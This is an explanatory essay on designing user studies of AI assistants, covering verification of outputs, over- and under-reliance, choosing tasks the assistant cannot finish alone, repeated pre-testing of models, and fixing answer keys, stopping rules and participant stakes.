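# Designing user studies of AI assistants: tasks that need human checking, seeded failures and within-subjects comparison

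## What these studies measure, and why an assistant that always succeeds spoils them

In a user study of an AI assistant, people do tasks with the assistant's help while researchers record how they work and how well the results turn out. The assistant may be a chatbot that writes code, an agent that operates a web browser, or a model that offers advice on a decision. In each case, a person gives the assistant a task, gets back an output (such as a program, a map or a price), and has to accept, correct or reject it. Researchers usually run these studies to compare two or more assistants, or two or more interfaces to the same assistant, and find out which one helps people do this well.

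Verification is whatever a person does to find out whether an output is correct before accepting, correcting or rejecting it, and it is harder than it looks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology firm ask a web-browsing agent how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Verification mostly failed, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right figure.

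### The vocabulary of a comparison

A condition is one of the systems or interfaces that a study compares. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (Ziegler, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared three: a map-making tool that people operate with buttons and sliders; GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that people operate by typing requests; and a version of the map tool that accepts both.

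In a within-subjects study, every participant works in every condition, so researchers can compare each person with themselves. Ziegler and colleagues had 18 people, two thirds of them data journalists, each make maps with all three tools. In a between-subjects study, each participant works in only one condition, and researchers compare groups. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave everyone the same task. The within-subjects design needs fewer people because it largely removes the effect of skill differences between participants.

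A drawback of within-subjects comparison is the order effect, a difference in results caused by when a condition appeared in the session rather than by its quality. Participants who began with the map tool, for example, learned to phrase requests in its terms and later did the same with Copilot.

A confound is anything besides the condition that differs between conditions and could explain the result. In a second experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each of three ways of summarising the agent's work came with its own set of tasks, so a higher score for one summary might only mean that its tasks were easier. The assistant's accuracy can be a confound too. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), the researchers engineered the assistant so that variation in the correctness of its answers would not confound the results.

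A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch at the top of the scale and no longer reveal differences between conditions. All 18 of Ziegler's participants reproduced the target map with both the original map tool and the combined version, so the completion rate cannot distinguish the two. Median completion times still differed, at 5 minutes 17 seconds against 7 minutes 11 seconds.

### Four possible outcomes

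An output is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. If a correction counts as a rejection, every trial falls into one of four cells.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| **Person rejects or corrects** | Under-reliance | Error caught |

Over-reliance and under-reliance are standard terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The right-hand column alone gives the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that people recognise as wrong. The left-hand column gives the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that they reject.

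Rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one rarely do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of a community health worker who uses a chatbot. If she rejects a correct answer, she falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers, and the patient gets the care that was available without the chatbot. If she acts on a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose. A single accuracy score counts both mistakes equally, which is one reason to report the cells separately.

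Some researchers use a finer scheme, in which the participant answers alone before seeing the assistant's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to a wrong one on the assistant's advice. Someone who agrees with the assistant may have thought the same thing already, so agreement alone doesn't show reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) applies similar definitions to teams answering questions with AI help. Wrong advice misled the teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice. These percentages can't be compared directly with detection and false alarm rates, because their denominators differ from those in the table above. The finer scheme suits short questions. When the assistant writes a whole program or plans a trip,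 the participant usually has no first answer to record, so researchers can use only the four cells.

### Automatic success

Automatic success means that the assistant completes the task from the task description alone, so the participant succeeds without checking or contributing anything. The right-hand column of the table is then empty, and someone who spends ten minutes verifying a correct output before accepting it is counted in the same cell as someone who accepts it unread. Raees and Papangelis make the general point that people who rely on every suggestion of a highly accurate system will perform well but are merely complying with it.

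An assistant that is usually right can also spoil these studies, because overall accuracy then barely separates participants who check its work from those who don't. If the assistant is right on 95% of tasks, a participant who accepts everything scores 95%, and one who checks flawlessly scores only five points more. A participant who checks imperfectly can even score lower than one who never checks. For example, someone who catches four in five wrong outputs but also rejects one in twenty correct ones scores 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.95, or a little over 94%.

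Small samples make this worse. Twelve people doing eight tasks each produce 96 trials. At a failure rate of 5%, only about five of those trials contain a wrong output, and a comparison of two systems leaves two or three for each. One extra catch then moves a system's detection rate by a third or a half. The chance that a participant meets no wrong output in eight tasks is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%, so roughly eight of the twelve would have no errors to catch and would contribute nothing to that rate. Recruiting more people would be an expensive fix, because collecting two dozen wrong outputs per system at this failure rate would take 120 participants.

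Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues got about that many from twelve people in their second experiment, because two of the three outputs shown with each summary were wrong. Participants judged 39% of the wrong outputs correctly when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The size of that gap is uncertain because the tasks behind each summary differed, but the gap is visible. If only one output in twenty had been wrong, the same 26-point gap would have added 1.3 points to the difference in overall accuracy, too little to notice.

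### Why the problem has grown

Researchers who ran studies between 2023 and 2025 could often count on the assistant to fail by itself. That is now much less safe, as Ziegler and colleagues found with their own tasks. Before starting their sessions in August 2025, they checked that Copilot could not finish a map from the task description alone. Only half of the participants completed the task with it. In July 2026 they gave the same descriptions to a newer coding agent, Claude Code, and it finished two of the three maps with no further input. If the study were repeated with that agent, success on those two maps would be automatic.

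AI models are also succeeding at longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. For GPT-5, the model behind Copilot in Ziegler's study, this was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Citing METR's November 2026 update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models manage tasks of about a working week. Participants in laboratory studies typically have only ten to thirty minutes per task.

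METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and easy to score, and most come from software work, so the trend does not carry over to everything people do. Unfortunately, these properties also make a task convenient for a user study. Assistants still fail at messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. Some tasks therefore still need a human check, though fewer of them look like the tidy exercises used in earlier studies.

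### Three questions, three kinds of study

Whether it matters that an assistant always succeeds depends on what the researchers want to find out. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), the researchers made sure the assistant was always right by giving it the solution to each of twelve fraction problems. They let participants use it freely, then took it away without warning and set three more problems. They wanted to know how people perform after relying on help, and errors in the help would have got in the way.

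Most studies of people working with an assistant address one of three other questions, and the choice of question determines every later step, from task selection to statistical analysis.

Some studies measure how well a person and an assistant do together, largely regardless of which of them produced the result. METR gave participants eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If the assistant had done all the work, this would still have been a valid finding about the assistant. A ceiling effect would be a problem, though, which is a reason to choose outcomes that can keep improving, such as running time. It can also be hard to compare working with AI to working without it. METR (2026) judged the data from such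 an experiment unreliable, mainly because more and more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI.

Joint results also leave out the person's effort. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, measured it by counting the tokens (the chunks of text a language model processes) that users wrote and read, with reading at half weight. Among travel-planning sessions in the top quality band, the weighted total ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a seventyfold difference that a success rate would not show.

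A study can measure whether people catch errors only if the assistant produces enough wrong outputs, which are the cases in the right-hand column of the table. In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface for reviewing an agent's finished work. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. If the agent had never failed, the researchers would have had no missed errors to examine and could easily have mistaken quick, confident acceptance for success.

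Some studies ask how people work with a tool. Ziegler and colleagues say they wanted to describe how people program when they can both click and type, not to decide which tool is better. Their most striking result was that only 181 of the 2,946 edits made with the combined tool, about 6%, came from written requests. Wrong outputs are less essential for this kind of study than for one about catching errors, but participants must still have something to do. If the assistant can finish the map from a pasted task description, the researchers may only see participants paste text.

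## Choosing tasks that the assistant cannot finish alone

Researchers can choose tasks that the assistant fails to complete from the task description alone, and run the assistant on them before the study to check. Ziegler and colleagues' rule is that people must be able to finish the task in the time allowed with every tool in the study, but no tool may be able to do all of it automatically. The rule also excludes tasks that nobody can finish with one of the tools, because a study using them would show only that the tool fails.

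### The rule in the map study

In Ziegler's study, each participant had 30 minutes per tool to write a JavaScript program that reproduced a map from *The Washington Post*. The researchers gave them an image of the map, links to the article and the data, and brief instructions on which features to reproduce. Participants had to run their program in an online editor, so code that crashed did not count. The researchers judged completion by a list of minimum features, which they did not show participants because it would have divided the task into steps for them.

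Before the sessions, the researchers pasted the full text of the task into Copilot and into the combined map tool, and neither could finish a map that way. In the study, everyone finished quickly with both map tools. Nine of the 18 participants did not finish with Copilot, and six of these gave up before their 30 minutes ended. The researchers estimate the median time with Copilot at more than 30 minutes.

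The tasks met the rule, but only barely for Copilot. Choosing better tasks is hard when the tools differ this much. An easier map would have left participants even less to do in the map tools, and nearly everyone who used Copilot might have failed with a harder one.

In the re-test of July 2026, Claude Code finished two of the three maps from only the task descriptions, images and links, so those two no longer met the rule. On the third, it set up its web browser without the graphics support the map needed, so its screenshots did not show the effects of its edits. It styled one layer wrongly and applied a wrong transformation to another. The first author, who knew the data, spotted both mistakes and had Claude Code fix them in two prompts.

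Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the third map might still suit a study that includes Claude Code. Relying on it seems risky, because a browser setting caused the agent's failure. A different computer or a software update could remove that obstacle without the model getting better at maps. Researchers therefore need to know why the assistant failed a task as well as how often.

The kind of failure also matters, especially in a study of checking. More than half of the participants at some point got code from Copilot that displayed no map at all. People can notice a visible failure like this without verifying anything. A silent defect gives no sign on the screen that anything is wrong. For example, one participant asked the combined tool to colour a map by the Democratic lead, and the tool coloured it by total votes instead. The map looked plausible, and the participant missed the mistake.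 Tasks that tend to produce silent defects are the ones to keep. If such tasks are scarce, researchers can insert errors into the outputs.

### A formal version of the rule

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CentaurEval*, express a similar rule as two inequalities. CentaurEval is a set of programming tasks meant to require both a person and an assistant. If A is an assistant working alone, H a person working alone and H+A the two together, a task qualifies when:

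Pr(A solves the task) ≤ θ

E[score of H+A] − E[score of H] ≥ δ, where δ > 0

A task qualifies if it meets two conditions. No assistant can solve it alone with a probability above θ, a threshold close to zero, and people score higher on average with the assistant than without it, by at least δ. Without the second condition, tasks on which the assistant is useless would also qualify.

To make ordinary algorithm problems hard for an assistant, Luo and colleagues added complications from real software work: requirements that leave important points unstated, diagrams of a program's structure or data, old code with little documentation, and business rules specific to one field. They also added tedious work, such as setup and data parsing, and specialised algorithms that most courses skip, so that the assistant would be worth using.

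The researchers then tested each task template, a pattern from which their system generates many versions of a task. Claude Sonnet 4, the model that participants would later use, tried 20 versions once each. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two other leading models of the time, each tried ten. The researchers accepted a template only if each model passed at most one attempt, which is 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10% for the other two. For 42 of the 45 templates in the final set, no model passed any attempt.

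Forty-five students and recent graduates each attempted four tasks, two with Copilot and two without, with an hour for each. They solved 18.89% of the tasks without Copilot (17 of 90) and 31.11% with it (28 of 90). Claude alone solved 0.67% (3 of 450). The improvement with Copilot is probably not luck. In a test that compared each person's results with and without it, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time if Copilot made no difference.

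The figure for Claude understates what it could do, because a solution counted only if it passed every hidden test, including limits on speed and memory. Claude often completed part of a task. Working alone, it passed 19% of the tests, compared with 34% for people alone and 50% for people with Copilot.

People with Copilot failed in more than two thirds of their attempts, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to reuse this method. In a comparison of two interfaces, such a low success rate could produce a floor effect, where scores bunch at the bottom of the scale and hide differences, just as a ceiling effect does at the top. Choosing tasks that the assistant fails alone does not prevent this. Only pilot sessions with people show whether they can finish the tasks in the time allowed.

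### Why suitable tasks go out of date

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, and that tasks will drop out as models improve. Some of their own tasks look likely to do so. One published example is to write a program that counts the numbers up to a given limit whose binary form reads the same in both directions. This is a standard programming puzzle, and the researchers say they made the full description wordier to make it hard for a model to parse. Much of the difficulty would disappear with a model that handles long descriptions better.

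Difficult algorithms have not been a lasting barrier either. In *ELABORATION*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled programming competition problems for studying people and models together. Thirteen models solved an average of 3.4% of the hard problems published after their training data ended. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, solved 5.8% of such problems, while o1-mini, released ten months later, solved 30.8%. The comparison is rough because the problems varied with each model's training date, but the average clearly understated what the best model could do.

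Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how the same thing happened repeatedly to a job test at Anthropic. Applicants had four hours to make a program run faster on a simulated chip, and they could use AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume found the point where the model began to struggle and made that the start of a new, two-hour version. The new version worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score.

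Hume next tried a problem based on one of the trickier optimisations in the team's own work. Claude made progress but could not find the best solution, so the problem seemed hard enough. Claude then solved it when Hume gave it a longer thinking budget. Hume concluded that the model had plenty of examples to draw on, because engineers on many platforms had struggled with similar problems. The current version uses puzzles in a tiny, artificial programming language. Hume regrets the loss of realism but reports that scores still match the quality of candidates' past work well.

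Information the assistant lacks is likely to be a more lasting obstacle. Suppose a newspaper never maps a county with fewer than ten survey responses, and only the participant knows this. Even a better model could not work out the rule from the task description. But once the participant types it in, the assistant may do everything else correctly. Missing information can therefore guarantee that the person contributes something, but it may leave them nothing to check. A study of verification needs tasks on which the assistant still makes mistakes after it has all the facts.

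### How much a pre-test proves

In a pre-test, researchers run the assistant on the study's tasks without a participant. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision programmers, revised tasks from earlier work and had two engineers check each one to confirm that advanced models could not solve it in a single attempt. This is sensible, but one failed run is weak evidence that a model cannot solve a task, because the same model often fails on one run and succeeds on the next.

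Results can differ widely between runs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a coding model attempted the same 980 web development tasks twice under the same conditions. It passed once and failed once on 113 of them (11.5%), even with the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, set to zero. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model five times on each of 32 coding scenarios. The model failed 17 scenarios at least once, but only one every time.

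Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. Their results are enough to estimate how often a first failure is just bad luck. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, so it would solve about 28% of the tasks it failed at first within four more tries. For a stronger agent, the rates were 63.5% and 76.2%, so the corresponding share was about 35%.

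Some newer models may be more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did the same 50 computer tasks five times, and its average score on each run was between 87.6% and 91.6%. The standard deviation of those averages was 1.8 percentage points, compared with the roughly 4 points expected if every task had an independent 90% chance of success on each run. This suggests that the model tended to fail on the same tasks each time, though five runs are too few to be sure. Researchers need to run their own assistant repeatedly to find out how consistent it is.

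Researchers can calculate how many runs they need. If the assistant finishes a task with probability p on each run, it fails n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n straight failures, the 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time. Any success rate below this bound remains plausible.

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of such a streak if the true rate is 50% | Chance of such a streak if the true rate is 15% |
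|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 85% |
| 5 | 45% | 3% | 44% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 20 | 14% | under 0.001% | 4% |
| 60 | 5% | under 0.001% | under 0.01% |

Even 20 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of about 14%. The test in CentaurEval is looser because it allows one pass. A template that Claude solves 15% of the time would have no passes in 20 attempts with probability 3.9% and exactly one with probability 13.7%, so it would be accepted about 18% of the time. Including the other two models makes the whole test stricter. If all three had a true rate of 15%, the template would be accepted only about 5% of the time. But only the runs with Claude matter for a study in which participants use Claude.

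A success rate of 14% is tolerable in most studies. If twelve people each do the task once, the assistant would finish it alone for one or two of them, and the other ten or so would still have something to do. At 50%, half the sessions would be wasted. Ten failures in a row are enough to rule out a rate that high, and twenty give a comfortable margin.

Single runs are especially misleading when researchers start with many candidate tasks. Suppose they have 30, and the assistant finishes each one half the time. If they ran each task once, the assistant would fail about 15, and those would look suitable. During the study, it would still finish each of those 15 half the time.

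### Running the pre-test

The pre-test should use the same model version as the study, with the same tools and settings. A cheaper or older model is a poor substitute. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four answer options for each question in a Ukrainian examination for judges, without the question itself, and removed the items for which it often picked the right answer. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, scored 51.5% on the same items, also without seeing the questions. Exam questions differ greatly from open-ended tasks, but the result illustrates the risk of screening with a weaker model.

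If participants can change the settings, the pre-test should include the most powerful ones available. Hume's problem seemed safe to use until the model had more time to reason. The assistant should also have the same access to files, websites and programs as in the sessions. The pre-test still covers only the tools that the researchers provide, so it doesn't account for a participant who opens another assistant in a second window.

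The prompt should be the laziest one that a participant might plausibly write, which usually means pasting in everything on the task sheet, including images and links. In the map study, the researchers used only the task text in the pre-test and added the screenshots in the re-test. Participants had the images from the start, so the re-test was closer to what a lazy participant could do.

*MUSE* (2026), a study of data science tools, asked participants to write their own prompts instead of copying the task description. That makes pasting less likely, but the assistant may do just as well with a quick paraphrase, so some of the runs should use short paraphrases.

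The pre-test should also include lazy follow-ups. When Copilot's code showed no map, one participant in the map study wrote, "It's not displaying. Please fix that". Such requests usually failed in 2025, but they might be enough for a newer assistant. The software behind CentaurEval reproduces such exchanges by feeding error messages back to Copilot until the visible tests pass or time runs out. A hint can be enough even if it doesn't suggest a method. Claude Opus 4.5 had stopped working on Hume's test after concluding that it could go no further, but it found the missing trick when Hume told it what score was possible. If the task sheet gives participants a target score, the pre-test should include that score.

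Researchers should repeat the pre-test just before the first session, because the provider may have updated the model since the tasks were chosen. They should record the model version, settings, date, prompts, number of runs and passes, and how each failure came about. If the provider changes the model during the study, researchers need to repeat the pre-test and record which participants used which version.

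A team that needs three map tasks and one spare might start with ten candidates and run the assistant ten times on each. In Ziegler's re-test, Claude Code took an average of about 13 minutes on each of the three maps, so 100 runs would take roughly 21 hours, or much less if several run at once. If the assistant finishes five of the tasks at least three times each and never finishes the other five, the team would reject the first five.

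The team then reads through the failures and finds that the assistant failed one task because a link to the data had expired. With the link repaired, it succeeds in eight runs out of ten, so the team drops this task too. The assistant fails all ten additional runs on each of the remaining four tasks, which puts the upper bound on its success rate for each at 14%. Three pilot participants finish all four within the time limit. Two days before the first session, the team runs each task five more times and finds that the provider has updated the model. The assistant now finishes one of the map tasks in four runs out of five, so the team replaces that task with the spare.

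### Does choosing tasks by failure bias the study?

Screening tasks with a model can bias a comparison against that model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy items out of language tests, then compared all the models on the remaining items. Stronger filtering models left items that were harder for every model, but the scores of the filtering model itself tended to drop the most. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter.

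Suppose assistants A and B can each finish 20 of 40 candidate tasks alone. Both can finish 14 of the tasks, each can finish six that the other cannot, and neither can finish the remaining 14. If the researchers keep only the 20 tasks that A fails, A finishes none of them and B finishes six. B then looks better, although the two were equally good on the full set.

Ziegler's rule avoids this because it excludes tasks that any of the tools can finish alone. In the example, only the 14 tasks that neither assistant can finish alone would remain. Assigning every task to each tool equally often across participants would not fix a one-sided selection, because the tasks themselves would still favour B. However, if B could finish many more tasks alone than A, screening with both assistants would remove those tasks, and the study would no longer reflect a real advantage of B. The researchers can still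 report this advantage by giving the number of tasks that each assistant finished in the pre-test.

An assistant can also fail because the task is defective. *SABRE* (2026) describes a method for building difficult image questions by keeping those that a model answers wrongly. It warns that a wrong answer may only mean that the question is ambiguous or the reference answer is incorrect, so people must check every question kept. Phang and colleagues likewise found that filtering favoured items on which human annotators disagreed. A task that the assistant always fails therefore needs a person to solve it before it goes into a study, especially if the researchers made it hard by leaving requirements unstated.

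A broader objection is that people don't normally spend their day on tasks that defeat the assistant. Choosing such tasks makes the assistant look worse than it usually is, and may lead participants to check more than they would at work. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) used tasks that were familiar to ordinary users, quick to do and personal enough for participants to care about the result. Tasks chosen this way should give a better picture of everyday use.

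This is a good reason not to use screened tasks to estimate how often people succeed with an assistant. It is a weaker objection to a study of what people do when the assistant is wrong, because such a study needs failures and ordinary tasks may supply too few. Its conclusions must then be limited to cases where the assistant is wrong. For instance, a study might find that people catch more mistakes with one interface than with another, without showing how often they would meet those mistakes in daily use.

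Tasks taken directly from people's work can also be unrepresentative. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), software developers worked on real issues from their own projects. One developer remarked that the issues were on the smaller side of their usual work. The researchers thought the selection might have favoured issues that were better defined than average, but could not tell in which direction this biased their result.

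The best remedy is to collect candidate tasks from ordinary use before screening them, and to report what happened to every candidate. If the assistant finished 30 of 40 candidates alone and the study used the other ten, readers know that the results concern a quarter of the sampled tasks. They can also see whether the rejected tasks were just shorter or were a different kind of task.

Published work often leaves out some of this information. Luo and colleagues report that two of their 45 templates failed expert review and were replaced, but they give the models' pass rates only for the final set. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, removed questions that were too easy for models. The paper acknowledges that it does not specify which models were used, the threshold or the number of questions removed, and that the effect on its rankings is therefore unknown. For a user study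 with a dozen candidate tasks, all of this would fit in a short table with one row per task, showing the number of runs, the number of passes for each assistant and the reason for keeping or rejecting the task.

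## Fixing the right answer, the stopping point and the stakes

Researchers can score a participant's checking only if they know whether the assistant's output was right. They also need a rule for when a task ends, and participants need a reason to care about the result. A task can pass the pre-test and still lack all three.

### One question, several right answers

The aquarium question that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used in their first study leaves out facts that determine its answer, though it sounds exact. The aquarium's prices vary by day. Three participants noticed, and each wanted a different figure: the average, the highest or the weekend price. Washington State residents can also tick a box for a resident price, but only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere.

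Some made-up prices show how much this matters. Suppose an adult ticket costs $40 on weekdays and $50 at weekends, a ticket for the five-year-old costs $30 or $35, and the two-year-old goes free. Residents get $5 off each paid ticket, and a family pass costs $250. The saving over four visits is then:

| | Weekday visits | Weekend visits |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-residents** | $190 | $290 |
| **Residents** | $130 | $230 |

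An agent that answers $190 has done the arithmetic correctly, but a participant who lives in Seattle and assumes weekend visits would be right to reject that answer. If the answer key lists $190, the study counts that rejection as a false alarm.

The researchers scored generously and accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. Strict marking therefore doesn't explain why most attempts were wrong.

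Borrowing questions from a benchmark does not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based their tasks on ideas from AssistantBench, a collection of web research questions with published answers. Where several answers were reasonable, they found that the benchmark used the one that was easiest to reach. Its answer to a question about shipping prices, for example, assumes that the parcel is not going to a home address, because a home address requires ticking a box. The agent made similar assumptions. It treated the family as living outside Washington when residency required ticking a box, but as residents at a children's museum that lists all its prices on one page. An agent and an answer key can thus agree because they share an unstated assumption, and a participant who questions it is marked wrong.

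Participants also changed what they counted as correct. One task was to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site and save the list. Of ten completed attempts, the researchers judged one correct, five wrong and four acceptable. In three of the acceptable attempts, the agent reached a reasonable answer by an unexpected route. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and thought this was "probably good enough". Under a strict answer key, this would count as over-reliance even though the participant had checked the output.

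Others added dishes to a restaurant order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format. The researchers adjusted their scoring to each person's new request, and scored both versions when someone changed the plan after the agent's final answer. This is reasonable in a study that explores how people use an agent, but risky in a comparison, because an interface that leads people to lower their demands would appear to produce more correct results. A safer rule is to score the first result a participant accepts against the original request and report later revisions separately.

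The pizza order in the same study was much easier to score because the right items were either in the shopping cart or not. Eight of nine completed attempts succeeded. In the ninth, the agent's log listed three items and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

For less clear-cut tasks, researchers should write down every assumption that changes the answer. The aquarium sheet might say that the family lives in Seattle and will visit on four Saturdays in March. The extra detail may help the assistant finish the task alone, so the team has to repeat the pre-test with the new wording. If participants only review finished outputs, the sheet can instead include facts that the assistant never received. Participants then have to notice that the assistant priced tickets for a family that doesn't match the sheet.

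### Allowing "insufficient information"

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, to judge finished runs of the agent. There were nine questions, three for each type of summary: the flowchart, the list of requirements and assumptions, and a short text with links to screenshots. Participants could say that the output was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they didn't have enough information to confirm it.

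The researchers had planned to treat every output as right or wrong, but during the sessions they realised that "insufficient information" was a valid answer for some tasks. One question asked for gyms within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park, in New York, that offer classes before 7 a.m. The agent reported that there were none, although the answer key lists three. A participant who sees only a record of an unsuccessful search can reasonably say that there isn't enough information to judge the agent's answer.

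Before the analysis, the first author decided that the third answer was valid for five of the nine tasks. The timing matters because researchers who have seen the scores could choose, even unintentionally, the rule that favours the interface they hope will win. It would be safer still for two people to mark the tasks independently before the first session, using pilot participants' answers to find the doubtful ones.

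A third answer option can also distort a comparison. According to the published task list, a participant who always chose "insufficient information" would have scored two out of three with the flowchart and with the linked text, but only one out of three with the list of requirements. The list still had the highest overall accuracy, so this imbalance does not explain its lead, but a similar one could decide the result of another study.

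One remedy is to follow up by asking, "If you had to decide now, would you use this answer?" Participants can still express doubt, and the researchers get an acceptance or a rejection for the four-cell table. The researchers should also report how often participants chose the third answer in each condition, since an interface may make people more hesitant without helping them find errors.

### Questions that take some checking and keep their answers

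Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred questions that people could not answer from a single screenshot. If one screenshot contains the whole answer, most people will answer correctly at a glance, and an interface for reviewing a long series of steps can do little to help.

Their question about hikes in Yellowstone National Park required more work. Each trail needed recommendations from at least three people with children and an average rating of at least 4.5 out of 5 over 50 or more reviews. The agent named Trout Lake, which is in the answer key, and Fairy Falls, which is not. It also missed three other trails in the key. A participant who checked only Trout Lake would have found nothing wrong.

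Answers to questions about the live web also change. The researchers had to update some AssistantBench answers for this reason. The answer to one of their questions was the worst-rated series with Ted Danson that had run for more than one season and was available on Amazon Prime Video. A few new reviews or an expired licence could change it. If that happened halfway through a study, a wrong output might become right, and participants who carefully checked the website would lose marks for it.

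Asking about a fixed date helps keep the answer from changing. Another question asked for the dog genome files that were most recent in May 2020, so later releases don't affect the answer, although the link may still break. For prices and reviews, the team can save copies of the relevant pages for participants to check against. This keeps the answer stable but limits how participants can check it, because other sites may conflict with the saved copies. If participants use the live web, someone should redo each task on the morning of every session and record the answer with the date.

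### Deciding when a task is finished

A rubric lists what a finished piece of work must contain. Researchers can show it to participants or hide it. Ziegler and colleagues hid it in the map study. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues in which developers had to write a basic web server that passed several automatic tests, and they could see the tests.

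Visible tests give every participant the same stopping point, which makes completion times easier to compare. But they also do much of the checking for the participant, and a coding agent can keep trying until every test passes. With a hidden rubric, participants have to decide for themselves what to inspect, which is the behavior a study of verification needs to observe. However, they may fail on a requirement they didn't know about.

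A sensible compromise is to state every requirement in ordinary prose on the task sheet but hide the tests and the answer key. For a map, the sheet could say that colours must show each county's Democratic lead, but not give the correct colour for any county. If pilot participants overlook a requirement because the sheet is unclear, the team should rewrite it.

When the rubric is hidden, participants must decide when to stop, because telling them that something is still missing would reveal the error. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) had 19 Microsoft developers work with a coding agent on 33 open issues (bug reports and feature requests) in projects they had contributed to. When a developer finished, the researcher asked whether they were satisfied enough to submit the change to the project. If not, they kept working for as long as the session allowed.

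The same rule is a poor measure of correctness. The developers judged that they had succeeded on 16 of 29 issues, not counting four they abandoned for outside reasons. But after 23% of their prompts, they watched the agent work and then checked neither its code changes nor its explanations. A fix with a defect that nobody noticed would still have counted as a success. Researchers can let participants decide when they are done, but an expert should then score the result against the hidden rubric.

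Some participants will run out of time. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) ended each coding session when the developer felt the goal was reached or after about 40 minutes, and in the second case they asked how much work remained. A comparison should record these two endings separately, because leaving a task unfinished is different from accepting a wrong result.

### Giving participants a reason to care

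Participants may not check work that means nothing to them, even if the researchers have a perfect answer key. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* describes three criteria for choosing tasks that avoid this problem. The study's 31 participants each did two tasks with commercial agents.

- **Familiarity:** Participants should ideally have done this kind of task before without AI. Any trouble they have is then more likely to come from the agent than from the subject.
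- **Speed:** Each task had to fit into 20 minutes, so that an hour's session had room for two tasks and an interview.
- **Emotional stakes:** Participants should care about the result. Otherwise, the researchers feared, they could "trivially declare victory" over work that they would never accept in real life.

The researchers chose three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, preparing slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on one's own development. Participants picked the destination and the topic of the talk, and the researchers told them that the slides should be ones they would be willing to present. One participant asked for slides about bats, got little more than photographs, and objected that they didn't know enough about bats to give a talk from pictures alone.

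The researchers wanted this kind of scrutiny, but the study had no impersonal tasks for comparison, so it can't show that the stakes caused it. Personal tasks did not make everyone critical, since the researchers report that participants were charitable towards both agents even when tasks failed. Studies therefore need to score results and not just ask participants whether they are happy with them.

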